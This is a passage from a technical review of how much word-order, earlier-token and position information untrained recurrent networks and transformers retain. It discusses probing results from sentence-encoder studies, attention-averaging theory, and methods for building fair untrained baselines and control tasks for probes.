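| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 1.08 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 8.78 | 1.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 9.58 | 1.15 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

An activation of 1 almost certainly comes from one of the first few steps, but an activation of 9 could come from step 15 or step 1,000.

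The starting state matters as much as the inputs. If the network starts at x(0) instead of zero, its gap from the steady state x̄ after t steps is Wᵗ(x̄ − x(0)). Starting the unit at −10 makes the gap twice as large at every step as starting it at zero, so positions stay as distinct as before for six or seven more steps. Starting it at 10, the steady value, removes the drift.

### A start token as a clock

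Many sequence models receive the same special token before every sequence. This token adds a vector v to the state at the start, which contributes Wᵗv to the state t steps later. In a network with many units, Wᵗv points in a different direction at each step, so a readout can find the number of steps since the token by picking the direction that best matches the state. This works even if the other inputs average to zero.

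The calculation is the same as for naming an earlier word by best match, with possible positions in place of possible words. For 28 possible positions and a start token whose vector is as long as the others, the orthogonal network with 500 units and a spectral radius of 0.93 decodes position with 95% accuracy for about ten steps, compared with about seven for naming words. Doubling the length of the token's vector adds nine or ten steps. Decoding fails once the token's trace has decayed too far. Without any decay, an orthogonal network of this size would still be right about 97% of the time at step 28.

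Neuroscientists have proposed similar clocks. According to the review *Time Perception* (2020), population-clock models assume that a stimulus sets off a sequence of activity patterns in a group of neurons, and that a readout neuron tells the time from these patterns. *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models* (2019) describes the same mechanism in an artificial recurrent network of 256 units. After a first pulse, the network's state followed nearly the same path on every trial, and its position on that path when a second pulse arrived gave the interval between the pulses. The network had learned a timing task, so this result shows that such a clock is usable but not that random weights provide a good one.

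### Ten probing tasks for sentence encoders

The most detailed published numbers on decoding sentence length come from Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*. They designed ten classification tasks that take one vector for a whole sentence as input. Each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences, all from a corpus of books and between 5 and 28 words long.

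Two tasks concern the surface of the sentence. In one, the probe assigns the sentence to one of six length bins of equal width. In the other, it identifies the one word from a list of 1,000 moderately common words that the sentence contains. Three tasks concern syntax: the depth of the parse tree, the sequence of phrases at its top, and whether two neighbouring words have swapped places. In the remaining five, the probe identifies the tense of the main verb, the number of its subject, the number of its object, whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb, and whether two clauses have changed order. Conneau and colleagues chose the sentences so that tree depth would not simply follow length. For the tense and number tasks, they also made sure that no verb or noun that determines the answer appeared in both the training and test sets.

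Their recurrent encoders were bidirectional LSTMs with two layers of 512 units and took pretrained 300-dimensional word vectors as input. Last-state encoders use the state at the end of the sentence as the sentence vector, while max-pooled encoders use each unit's largest activation over all the words. The table gives the percent accuracy of both on length, measured with a hidden-layer probe, and on word content, measured with logistic regression.

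| Training of the encoder | Length, last state | Word, last state | Length, max-pooled | Word, max-pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7 | 43.8 | 73.3 | 88.8 |
| Reproducing the sentence | 99.3 | 23.3 | 99.1 | 17.5 |
| Translating into French | 83.5 | 55.6 | 80.1 | 58.3 |
| Producing a parse tree | 94.0 | 14.0 | 93.3 | 10.3 |
| Predicting the next sentence | 68.1 | 35.9 | 66.0 | 35.7 |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 75.9 | 47.3 | 71.7 | 87.3 |

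Always guessing the most common class gives 20.0% accuracy on length and 0.5% on word content. The length test set was not perfectly balanced, since six equally common bins would give 16.7%. A Naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the words in the sentence, scores 97.8% on word content but 22.7% on length.

The average of the pretrained word vectors does far better on length, at 66.6%. Averages over long sentences tend to lie closer to the overall average of the language, which gives a clue to length even though the average keeps no word order and does not grow with the number of words. Distance from the overall average is a nonlinear feature, which may be why logistic regression on the same vectors reaches only 54.8%.

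### Length from the last state

The theory of drift applies to last-state encoders because their probe receives a single network state. It predicts that an untrained encoder will separate short sentences from the rest but confuse long ones with one another.

How quickly the positions merge depends on the initial weights. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, drew the weights of their random LSTMs uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d, where d is the number of hidden units. For any d, the eigenvalues of W fill a disc of radius about 0.58. Under the near-linear approximation used for Zhang and Bowman's encoders, the recurrent matrix is 0.5 I + 0.25 W, with a spectral radius of about 0.64.

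If Conneau and colleagues' encoders started from similar weights, the gap in the first layer would shrink to 3% of its initial size after 8 words and 0.5% after 12. The gap in the second layer would shrink more slowly, to about 11% after 8 words and 3% after 12, because that layer's input is still drifting. Lengths beyond the second bin, which ends at 12 words, should therefore be nearly indistinguishable.

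The measured 36.7% is consistent with this explanation. A probe that recognized every sentence in the shortest bin and guessed among the other five would score 33%, and one that recognized the two shortest bins would score 50%. The untrained encoder also scores 30 points lower than the plain average of its own input vectors, so most of the length information in the words is lost by the last state.

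The fit is not strong evidence for drift, because the last few words of a sentence may also give some information about its length, and Conneau and colleagues report only total accuracy, not which bins the probe confused. They also do not say whether the backward half of the last state has processed the whole sentence or only its final word. If it has processed only the final word, that half contributes almost no information about length.

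Word content can be decoded over a similarly short distance. Suppose sentence lengths are spread evenly from 5 to 28 words and the target word is equally likely to be at any position. A probe that identified only the last six words would score about 45%, as would one that identified only the first three and last three. The untrained last-state encoder scores 43.8%, roughly what would be expected if word traces fade.

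Every kind of training raised the last-state score on length, and most more than doubled it, the opposite of what Zhang and Bowman found for neighbouring words. Keeping length helps an encoder support a decoder, which has to stop at the right point. Trained gates can also hold a cell almost unchanged for many steps, which random gates near 0.5 cannot.

### Length from the maximum over all states

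Max-pooled encoders can reveal length without any memory, because the largest of many random numbers tends to be larger than the largest of a few. For independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the maximum averages 1.16 for 5 draws and 2.0 for 28. Each unit of a max-pooled encoder takes one such maximum, and a probe can combine hundreds of them. This works even if W is zero, so m(k) does not limit it.

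Untrained encoders score 73.3% on sentence length with max pooling and 36.7% with only the last state. Conneau and colleagues remark that last-state encoders beat max-pooled ones only on length. This is true of all their trained pairs, but in the untrained pair the max-pooled encoder does better on length. They also suggest that multiplying word vectors by a random recurrent matrix provides a form of positional encoding. The last-state result shows that this encoding is weak by the end of a sentence, and pooling probably accounts for much of the difference between the two untrained scores.

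Wieting and Kiela's experiments help to separate the two. They ran the same ten tasks on three kinds of random encoder, each with 4,096 numbers per sentence and pretrained word vectors as input:

| Encoder | Length | Word content | Swapped neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random projection of each word, then pooling | 64.4 | 97.1 | 49.8 |
| Random LSTM | 72.8 | 94.1 | 55.2 |
| Echo state network | 78.8 | 92.4 | 62.9 |
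| InferSent, trained to judge implication | 80.6 | 93.5 | 57.3 |

The random projection has no recurrence and still reaches 64.4% on length. Random recurrence adds 8 points in the LSTM and 14 in the echo state network, which comes within 2 points of the trained encoder. Recurrence also lifts accuracy at detecting swapped neighbouring words above chance, as expected if the states depend on word order. Some of the gain on length may come from drift, because a unit whose average keeps rising reaches a higher maximum in a longer sentence. Part of the echo state network's lead may also come from its settings, several of which Wieting and Kiela tuned. They consider this tuning the likely reason for its advantage on other tasks.

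Conneau and colleagues' untrained max-pooled LSTM detected a replaced noun or verb 73.3% of the time, where chance is 50%, and they concluded that the architecture must have a further built-in bias. But Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM, also max-pooled, scored 49.7%. The encoders differ in size, depth and word vectors, but an artefact of padding is a plausible explanation for the gap. Software often pads short sentences with zeros to match the longest in a batch. If it also pools over the zeros, negative maxima become zero, and Wieting and Kiela found that this alone noticeably changed accuracy on some datasets. The two random LSTMs' length scores agree to within a point, so they do not raise the same doubt.

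Conneau and colleagues' third architecture, a convolutional network, scored 90.3% on sentence length without training. It adds explicit positional encodings to its word vectors, so this score does not measure recurrent memory.

### Predictions without a test

The theory's main prediction is that the best spectral radius increases with the position being decoded, and neither group tested it. For a single unit, the separation between positions t and t + 1 is greatest when the squared radius is t/(t + 1). The best radius is therefore about 0.91 for telling step 5 from step 6, 0.95 for step 10 from step 11, and 0.98 for step 27 from step 28. A larger radius keeps late positions distinct, but it also retains more of the random variation in the inputs, which makes early positions harder to tell apart. Wieting and Kiela tried radii of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, but they chose among them by accuracy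 on other classification tasks and reported length accuracy only for the selected model. Their encoders also pooled over all states, so even length accuracy at every radius would have reflected both drift and pooling.

The pattern of errors would be easier to check, because it requires no new encoders. In the one-unit example, with lengths spread evenly over Conneau and colleagues' six bins, the best classifier would be right 41% of the time. It would recognize 78% of the sentences in the shortest bin but only 14% of those in the fifth. It would recognize 56% of those in the longest bin, because it would assign every high activation to that bin. There is no reason to expect this pattern from a probe that relied on the final words instead.

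Removing the average input would test whether it is what makes position decodable. With the average word vector subtracted from every word vector, biases set to zero and no start token, a linear probe on the last state of a near-linear random network should recover almost no information about position. Any remaining accuracy would have to come from the words, for instance because long sentences begin or end differently from short ones. A probe with a hidden layer would do somewhat better, since it could still use the growing variance of the state.

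## Earlier tokens and position in untrained transformers

A transformer gives every token its own vector of d numbers and updates these vectors in a series of layers. It has no recurrent state, so no matrix like W carries a trace from one step to the next. Information moves between tokens only through attention. In causal attention, which language models use, the update at position m draws only on positions 1 to m. Three random matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The score for each available position is the dot product of its key with the query at position m, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The result is the weighted average of the values. Several attention heads do this in parallel, an output matrix combines their results, and a residual connection adds the combined result to the vector at position m. A feed-forward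 network (MLP) then processes each vector separately.

The dimension of the state, d, also limits how much a linear readout can recover from an untrained transformer. A probe usually reads the vector at one position, which is a fixed function of the tokens so far, so it can recover the equivalent of at most d uncorrelated numbers about them. In the smallest GPT-2 model, d = 768, so recovering a single token vector with 768 independent entries would use the whole capacity. This limit applies to one vector, not to the whole model, which keeps all the earlier vectors and can attend to them again in the next layer. The steady decline in recall with distance seen in random recurrent networks does not carry over, because attention with random weights treats near and distant tokens almost alike.

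### Nearly equal attention

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, derive this from the usual initialization of GPT models, which draws the entries of every matrix from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.02. Layer normalization first rescales each vector so that its entries have mean 0 and variance 1. Each query or key entry is then a sum of d = 768 random terms and has variance dσ² = 0.31. An attention score is the sum of 64 products of a query entry and a key entry, divided by √64, so its variance is (dσ²)² = 0.094 and its standard deviation is 0.31. After the softmax, the weights at position m typically lie within about 30% of 1/m.

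Chi and colleagues give a smaller variance for the scores, d²σ⁴/H, where H is the number of heads, or 0.0079 for 12 heads. The division by H is a mistake, because their proof counts only d/H entries in each row of the query matrix, and a row has d entries. The attention weights are therefore nearly equal when dσ² is well below 1, however many heads there are. The correction matters little at a width of 768, where unequal weights raise the variance of the average by only about 10%, and simulations by Chi and colleagues also show almost even attention. At a width of 4,096 with the same σ, the scores would have a standard deviation of 1.6, and the weights would be far from equal.

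Many current models use RoPE, which encodes position by rotating queries and keys through angles proportional to their positions. Chowdhury (2026) points out in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* that rotating a random Gaussian vector does not change its distribution, so RoPE does not change the average attention weights before training.

### What one average loses

With equal attention weights, position m receives a fixed random matrix times the average of the m vectors so far. Each token has weight 1/m, so older tokens count as much as recent ones, but every token's share shrinks as the prefix grows. The previous token accounts for 10% of the variance of the average at position 10 and 1% at position 100. In the first layer of Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM, by contrast, the previous word's estimated share was 20% wherever it stood in the sentence.

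The average also doesn't record token order. In a recurrent network, the number of times W has multiplied a word's vector marks the word's lag. Attention multiplies every token by the same matrix, so a probe can identify the tokens in the prefix but not which came last. The crosstalk is √(m/d), the same as in the recurrent network that never forgets, where a decoder reading 500 units can name any of 20 words by its lag with 95% accuracy. With an average of 20 tokens, even a probe that identified them all and knew the current one would have to guess which of the other 19 came just before it. It would be right about 5% of the time if the tokens were independent, though in real text it could also use context to guess.

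Adding position vectors does not by itself make the average depend on token order. Many transformers add a vector pᵢ to the token vector tᵢ at position i, but the average of the sums tᵢ + pᵢ is the average token vector plus the average position vector. The average position vector depends only on m, so swapping two earlier tokens does not change the average of the sums.

Unequal attention weights can restore some information about token order. Each attention score is the sum of a token term and a position term. The softmax exponentiates this sum, so a token's weight depends on its position. With token and position vectors of equal size, position typically changes a token's weight by about 20% at d = 768.

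The MLP can also restore some order, because its activation function produces products of token and position entries. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong et al., 2026) reports that the inputs to the GELU activation have a standard deviation of about 0.55 after layer normalization. At that scale, such products can make up at most about a tenth of GELU's output variance. They reach later positions only through the next layer's attention, which dilutes them again. A probe for the previous token must also detect a different combination at each m, because the previous position changes, and a single linear readout cannot do that.

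### A second layer favours early tokens

Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, explains that a causal transformer without position vectors can distinguish different orders of the same tokens if it has more than one layer, and traces the result to work from 2019. The second layer averages vectors that are already averages. Token 1 is part of all of them, while token 9 is part of only those from position 9 on. After two rounds of equal averaging, the token at position i has weight

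(1/m) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/m)

at position m. Chowdhury derives the weights for any number of layers and adds the residual connection by letting each layer keep a share 1 − α of the old vector and take a share α from the average. For position 10 the weights are:

| Token at position | One average | Two averages | Two layers with residual connections, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.293 | 0.123 |
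| 2 | 0.10 | 0.193 | 0.098 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.085 | 0.071 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.034 | 0.058 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.021 | 0.055 |
| 10 (current) | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.303 |

The residual connection preserves the current token, but leaves the token just before it with the smallest weight. This is nearly the reverse of a recurrent network, where the trace is strongest for the current word and weakens with each step back.

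*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) proves a more general version of this result. It assumes that later positions never put more weight on an initial stretch of the text than earlier positions do, which is true of equal averaging. Under this condition, the total weight of the first k tokens at the final position never falls as layers are added. Stronger residual connections shift weight towards recent positions. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) also finds that causal attention favours early positions in deep networks, and that relative position encodings partly offset this.

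Chowdhury tested the weights on an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with 2,048 tokens of input, measuring how strongly the final vector responds to a small change at each position. The rank correlation with the theory was 0.99, as was the correlation between versions with and without RoPE. Layer normalization enlarges later vectors more, because averages over longer prefixes are smaller, but the theory leaves it out on the assumption that it scales every position alike. In the example above, normalization reduces the advantage of token 1 over token 9 after two averages from a factor of 14 to about 8. It does not change the order of the tokens, and a rank correlation depends only on order.

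Chowdhury presents the result as an explanation of why language models use information in the middle of a long prompt poorly. But every term of his formula except the one for the current token stays flat or falls towards the end of the prompt, so the lowest point is just before the final token, not in the middle. In a pretrained Qwen2 model, the influence of the final token spread back over the last 10–15% of the prompt, which Chowdhury attributes to training. These models therefore acquire good access to recent tokens through training, whereas an untrained recurrent network has it from the start.

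### Previous-token probes

Under the averaging account, a probe for the previous token should do much worse on an untrained transformer than on an untrained recurrent network, and its accuracy should fall as the position m increases. Further layers make the order recoverable in principle, but the signal is weak. In the column for two averages, the weights of tokens 8 and 9 differ by 0.0125, which is less than the standard deviation of the crosstalk in each best-match score (about 0.015 with d = 768). The weights of tokens 1 and 2 differ by 0.1, so the same decoder would find the first token much more easily than the previous one. A regression might reduce the crosstalk, but the first token's signal would still be stronger than the previous token's.

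The MLPs also make earlier tokens harder to decode. Li and colleagues fed random sequences through an untrained 12-layer GPT-2 model and found an average cosine similarity of 0.46 between the final-position vectors of different sequences. The similarity was 0.25 with only the MLPs and almost 0 with only attention. GELU's output has a nonzero average, so each MLP adds a component that all inputs share. Attention then averages away the differences between tokens but keeps the shared component. In a simplified network with one ReLU layer followed by an average over 128 tokens, the similarity reached 0.98, so only about 2% of the squared length differed between sequences. A linear probe can subtract the shared part with a constant, but a probe with a weight penalty or little training has difficulty using the small remainder, as it does with the weak directions of Gaussian recurrent networks.

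The closest published test of recall is in *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024), which describes a two-layer transformer with vectors of 8 numbers, trained on a task that requires comparing recent tokens with earlier ones. The inputs were sequences of ten independent values of +1 or −1. A linear probe had to reconstruct the last four from the first layer's output, and its error fell significantly as the transformer trained. The vectors were large enough to hold four numbers before training, so their size did not limit the untrained model. Training had the opposite effect on Zhang and Bowman's LSTMs, making neighbouring words harder to decode. The comparison is only suggestive, since the small transformer's task required it to store recent tokens.

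Voita and colleagues attribute the LSTM result to forgetting during training. That explanation probably does not apply to transformers, because untrained attention already loses most information about token order.

### Fixed random layers with trained embeddings

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, tested what a readout can extract from fixed random layers. They froze the layers of two-layer transformers with 1,024-dimensional vectors and trained only the token vectors, the position vectors and the output matrix. In one variant they trained only the output matrix, which they note is the same setup as reservoir computing. The table gives percent accuracy on three tasks.

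| Trained parts | Looking up a value | Decimal addition | Balanced parentheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output matrix only | 17.7 | 27.3 | 92.3 |
| Token vectors and output matrix | 98.5 | 48.5 | 100 |
| Token and position vectors | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All vectors and output matrix | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The lookup task presents up to 30 pairs, each a marker followed by a value, then repeats one of the markers, and the model must name the value that followed it. This is a good test of the averaging account because the answer depends entirely on which tokens were adjacent. With 1 to 30 pairs and values drawn independently from 127 numbers, a guesser who knew only how often each value occurred and always named the most frequent one would be right about 16.5% of the time. The trained readout on random layers scored 17.7%, so it appears to have had almost no information beyond these counts.

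Zhong and Andreas also tested transformers with vectors of 512 numbers in which they replaced attention with a plain running sum of all tokens so far. These models scored 17.67% on lookup and 26.39% on addition, almost the same as the readout-only models. The running-sum models scored 97.32% on parentheses, which a sum can mostly solve because it shows whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match.

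The scores in the last two rows of the table do not show that an untrained transformer stores the order of ordinary input, because training the vectors moves the inputs into directions to which the random query and key matrices respond strongly, and attention is no longer equal. In the lookup task, for example, each value attended to its marker through a head in the first layer, and the repeated marker attended to the right value through a head in the second. Zhong and Andreas find that the activity then occupies a low-dimensional part of the space. Smaller random networks had too few suitable directions. With vectors of 16 numbers, accuracy on lookup was 7.5% even when all the vectors and the output matrix were trained.

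An untrained baseline with frozen random layers can use attention in ways that a fully random model cannot if its token vectors are trained or taken from a trained model.

### Position from the size of the average

An untrained transformer keeps little information about token order, but its vectors indicate how many tokens came before. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) found in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* that trained causal models without position encodings perform competitively, and that probes can decode absolute position from their vectors. They conjectured that causal attention lets a model infer the number of earlier tokens. Chi and colleagues tested whether this requires training.

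Researchers froze a 12-layer transformer at its random initial weights, without position vectors. They fed it sequences of 512 random Gaussian vectors in place of tokens, so that word order and meaning could give no clue to position. They then trained a probe with a hidden layer to predict each vector's position. Always guessing the middle position gives an average error of 128 positions. The probe did better, and its error decreased with more transformer layers.

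The explanation follows from the averaging account. Suppose the vectors are independent and attention is equal. Each entry of a value has variance dσ², and the average of m independent values has variance dσ²/m. The output matrix multiplies this by dσ² again, so each entry of the attention output at position m has variance

d²σ⁴/m

With d = 768 and σ = 0.02, the formula gives a variance of 0.094 at position 1, 0.0094 at position 10 and 0.00018 at position 512. In simulations of the first layer, the variance followed the formula closely, and the fit improved as σ decreased. At larger σ the attention weights are less equal, but the variance still fell with position.

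The residual connection then adds the original vector, whose entries have variance σ² = 0.0004, and layer normalization rescales the sum to unit variance. Overall size no longer varies with position, but Chi and colleagues show that the variance of an individual entry still depends on m, since the random matrices amplify some entries more than others. Position also survives in the proportion between the original vector and the attention output, which normalization does not change. The original vector contributes 0.4% of the variance at position 1, half at about position 236 and 68% at position 512. The two parts vary most along different directions, so a probe can estimate their proportion.

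A probe can read position only as precisely as it can estimate the variance. With 768 numbers, the best estimate has a relative error of about √(2/768), or 5%. The variance changes by a fraction of about 1/m from position m to the next, so even a probe that saw the attention output alone could tell neighbouring positions apart only up to about position 20. At position 500 its error would be about 25 positions. Later layers may help by providing more measurements of the same quantity. Chi and colleagues also attribute the poor decoding of late positions in trained models to the flattening of the variance. In BERT, every position attends to the whole text, so the variance does not depend on position.

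The first attention layer of an untrained transformer lacks the drift that reveals position in a recurrent network. Attention weights sum to 1, so the average of the layer's output is the same at every position, even when the token vectors have a nonzero average. Only the spread of the output changes with position, and a linear probe cannot read spread. In later layers, normalization and the MLPs can turn differences in spread into differences in the average.

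Chi and colleagues assume that the input vectors are all different, which is not true of text. If two random tokens are the same with probability c, the variance of the average is proportional to 1/m + c(1 − 1/m) instead of 1/m. With c = 0.01, it falls by only about 40% between positions 100 and 500, compared with 80% for independent vectors. Position should therefore be harder to decode from real text than from Gaussian vectors, especially late in a sequence. Chi and colleagues suggest using word frequencies to refine the estimate. They also checked the formula on a model trained on web text without position vectors. In the lowest layer, attention was still nearly even and the variance fell with position, but the higher layers did not follow the theory.

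### Similar vectors at nearby positions

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, describe a second signal. The averages at neighbouring positions share most of their tokens, so they point in similar directions. If attention is equal and the token vectors are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between the averages at positions k and l, with k before l, is √(k/l). This is 0.95 for positions 10 and 11, 0.71 for 10 and 20, and 0.5 for 10 and 40.

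Their adjacency score measures how consistently the similarity between vectors decreases with distance. For each position, it is the fraction of pairs of vectors up to that position in which the nearer vector is also more similar to the vector at that position. The score is 1 if the nearer vector is always more similar, and about 0.5 for random vectors. The table shows scores for six-layer transformers without position encodings on a task of reversing a string of digits. As before, σ is the standard deviation of the initial weights.

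| Model | Token vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, σ = 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Untrained, σ = 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Trained, from σ = 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

One causal layer is enough to create the pattern, but the pattern disappears when the initial weights are ten times larger. The averaging account explains why. With 384-dimensional vectors, dσ² is 0.15 at the usual scale and 15 at the larger one. At the larger scale, the softmax gives nearly all the weight to a few tokens, so the averages at neighbouring positions have little in common. Transformers without causal attention showed no such pattern, whether trained or untrained.

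Zuo and colleagues compared three inputs to a position probe with several hidden layers: the vector itself, its variance, and its cosine similarity to the last vector in the sequence. Similarity gave the best results in almost all layers. In untrained models, the vector itself gave the worst results. They conclude from this that untrained models contain no fixed information about absolute position.

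This does not follow, because the variance is computed from the vector alone, and in untrained models it ordered the positions almost as well as similarity did. The probe more likely failed because of its training. Zuo and colleagues fitted it to 1,600 samples containing only the digits 5 to 9 and tested it on the digits 0 to 4, whose random vectors point in directions unrelated to those of the training digits. Chi and colleagues drew new random vectors for every sequence and trained on far more data, so their probe had to learn a feature that does not depend on particular tokens. The comparison also favours similarity, because similarity uses a second vector from a known position at the end of sequences of fixed length.

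Training weakens both signals in the upper layers. On the four tasks that Zuo and colleagues studied, the variance of the last layer's vectors scored between 0.43 and 0.85 after training, compared with 0.97 or more before. Voita and colleagues also found that position information fades towards the top of trained transformers with position vectors, more so in language models than in translation encoders.

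Zuo and colleagues state that neither signal is likely to explain fully how models without position encodings reach 100% accuracy on tasks that depend on position, because probes using either one still make errors. Both signals also indicate only a vector's position in the sequence, not which token appeared at a given earlier position. Reversing a string requires identifying that token, so a model must learn uneven attention to do it.

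## Using predicted memory as a baseline for probes

A researcher who decodes earlier words from a trained model usually wants to know whether the model retains them because of training. Memory theory estimates how much history a network with random weights would retain, and an untrained copy of the model allows a direct measurement. The reliability of the comparison depends on how closely the two networks match, how accurately the researcher estimates what a probe can guess, and the data used for each score.

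### Building the comparison

The untrained network has to match the trained one in everything except training, including width, initialization and input scale, each of which can change how much of its past input a random network retains. A copy of the model saved before the first training step, if one exists, meets all these conditions.

An untrained baseline can use either trained or random word vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ran an untrained LSTM on ELMo's trained word vectors. Comparing a trained model with this kind of baseline isolates the effect of training the recurrent layers, whereas a baseline with random word vectors would also include the effect of training the vectors. The choice matters even more in transformers, because trained vectors can influence which tokens random attention focuses on.

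The next step is to predict recovery at each lag. For a nearly linear network, one can compute the length of each word's trace and apply the accuracy formula for best-match decoding. For other networks, one can simulate the untrained copy and fit a readout for each lag. Doing both is worthwhile where possible. A simulated curve far below the computed one suggests too few probe examples, limited precision or crowded directions. A simulated curve above the computed one suggests that the probe is inferring words from context.

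The accuracy achievable by guessing has to be estimated separately. The best guess from the current word alone gets worse with lag, but the best guess from all the words after the target does not. At lag 10, ten known words follow the target, including the one right next to it, while at lag 1 there is only one. Guessing can therefore be at least as accurate at lag 10 as at lag 1, so it matters most where memory is weakest.

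Subtracting the floor from the probe's score does not isolate memory, even when the scores are in bits instead of percentages. Suppose the target is one of 1,024 equally likely words, the context narrows it to 32 candidates, and the state narrows it to a different 32, with only the correct word in common. Context and state each supply 5 bits, so subtraction gives zero, even though the state supplies the 5 bits needed to identify the word from the context. *Conditional probing* (2021) avoids this by using two probes, one given the context and a vector of zeros, the other given the context and the state. The difference between their scores estimates what the state adds, which would be 5 bits in this example.

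*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) adds a ceiling, the best prediction from the full input, and reports the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that a probe recovers. In one experiment, a change in the data lowered a probe's R² (the share of variance it explains) from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share recovered barely changed, from 78% to 82%. When the probe predicts an earlier word, the ceiling is 100% because the full input contains that word. Neither the floor nor the ceiling depends on the network's architecture, so the untrained network is a third reference point. It can lie anywhere below the ceiling, and even below the floor if the probe cannot learn to use context from random states.

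Both the untrained network and the probe need several seeds, because one random draw may be unusually good or bad. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* reports a case where changing the probe's seed reversed the ranking of two ELMo layers. The first layer scored 97.48% and the second 97.31% with one seed, but they scored 97.38% and 97.48% with another. The final comparison should cover whole curves, lag by lag, because very different curves can have the same total. For saturating units, the total also means little without the input scale.

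### Memory that comes from too little data

A readout fitted to a small sample appears to recover inputs that have left no trace. Ballarin and colleagues analyse a simple estimate of m(k) for a linear network whose activations are uncorrelated and have variance 1. For each of the N units, the estimate averages the product of the activation and the input k steps earlier over the T − k available pairs in a sample of T steps, then sums the squares of these averages. Each average has a random error with variance of about 1/(T − k). Because the averages are squared, these errors raise the estimate instead of cancelling, by about N/(T − k) in total. A further error term shrinks exponentially with lag.

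With N = 100 and T = 1,000, the overestimate is 0.10 at lag 0 and 0.20 at lag 499. It adds up to about 69 over lags 0 to 499, so a network with a capacity of 100 appears to have a capacity of 169. With T = 10,000, the total overestimate over the same lags is about 5. Ballarin and colleagues simulated a network of this size with an orthogonal W and found that the overestimate was still noticeable with about 100 times as many samples as units.

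An ordinary regression also estimates the covariance of the activations from the sample, which keeps each m(k) at or below 1. Ramachandran and Massar show that the excess then disappears where recall is perfect. If the size of the regression error is unrelated to the size of the state, their formula gives an excess of about (1 − m(k))N/T. A network that recalls its last 100 inputs perfectly would then have a total excess of about 59 at T = 1,000, not 69. When there are no more samples than units, the regression generally fits any target exactly, so the estimated m(k) is 1 at every lag.

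Held-out evaluation removes the inflation because the fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the training sample, which are unrelated to the target in new data. If the network retains nothing about an input, the squared correlation between the probe's prediction and that input averages about 0.0001 on 10,000 new samples, however many units the network has. Five hundred such lags add only 0.05 to the total. For text, the new samples should come from other documents, since words tend to recur within a document.

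Errors in the probe's weights act as noise on new data and lower the score. With 100 units, 1,000 training samples and a true m(k) of 0.1, the squared correlation is about 0.19 on the training data and 0.05 on new data. At a true value of 0.9, the new-data score is 0.89, so the score drops mainly for weak memories. A fair comparison therefore needs the same number of probe examples for the trained and untrained networks.

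Probes for words often have few examples per class. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) fitted linear probes to predict nearby tokens, up to three places back, from the states of two Llama language models. They used 428,000 training tokens, an average of about 13 examples per vocabulary entry for the model with a vocabulary of 32,000.

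Ramachandran and Massar's estimators (2026) correct the training-data score so that no data need be held back. The excess is proportional to 1/T, so doubling the full-sample estimate and subtracting the average of the two half-sample estimates cancels it. This method is called Richardson extrapolation. In the example above, the full-sample estimate is 0.19 and the half-sample estimates average 0.28, so the corrected estimate is 2 × 0.19 − 0.28 = 0.10, the true value.

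Before extrapolating, they set to zero every capacity they cannot distinguish from the excess. With 100 roughly Gaussian units, 1,000 samples and uniform inputs, their cutoff is about 0.135, which removes most lags with a true m(k) below 0.04. This keeps false recall out of the total but also cuts off the long tail of weakly recalled inputs in networks with a spectral radius near 1. They also generate inputs with Sobol sampling, which covers the input range more evenly than random draws, and found that this reduced the errors.

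The proofs for these estimators assume independent samples, but successive states of a recurrent network share most of their history. The words of a corpus also cannot be chosen by Sobol sampling. The estimators are therefore better suited to simulated memory curves than to probes on text, where held-out accuracy is simpler.

### Control tasks and description length

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks, which assign each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For part-of-speech tagging, the label is one of the 45 tags, drawn according to how common the tags are. No model can have learned these labels in training, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

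On the first recurrent layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe gained almost nothing on real tags but could memorize far more. When its hidden layer was reduced to ten units, it still scored 97.2% on real tags, but its accuracy on random tags fell to 80.6%.

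Hewitt and Liang present control tasks as a complement to untrained networks, and their results show why both are necessary. A linear probe's tagging accuracy was almost the same on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) as on their untrained LSTM (96.3%), but its selectivity, which is tagging accuracy minus accuracy on random labels, was 31.4 on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained LSTM. The probe learned random labels less well from ELMo (65.2%) than from the untrained LSTM (75.7%). Word identity was easier to read from the random states, and the probe on ELMo had to rely more on other information.

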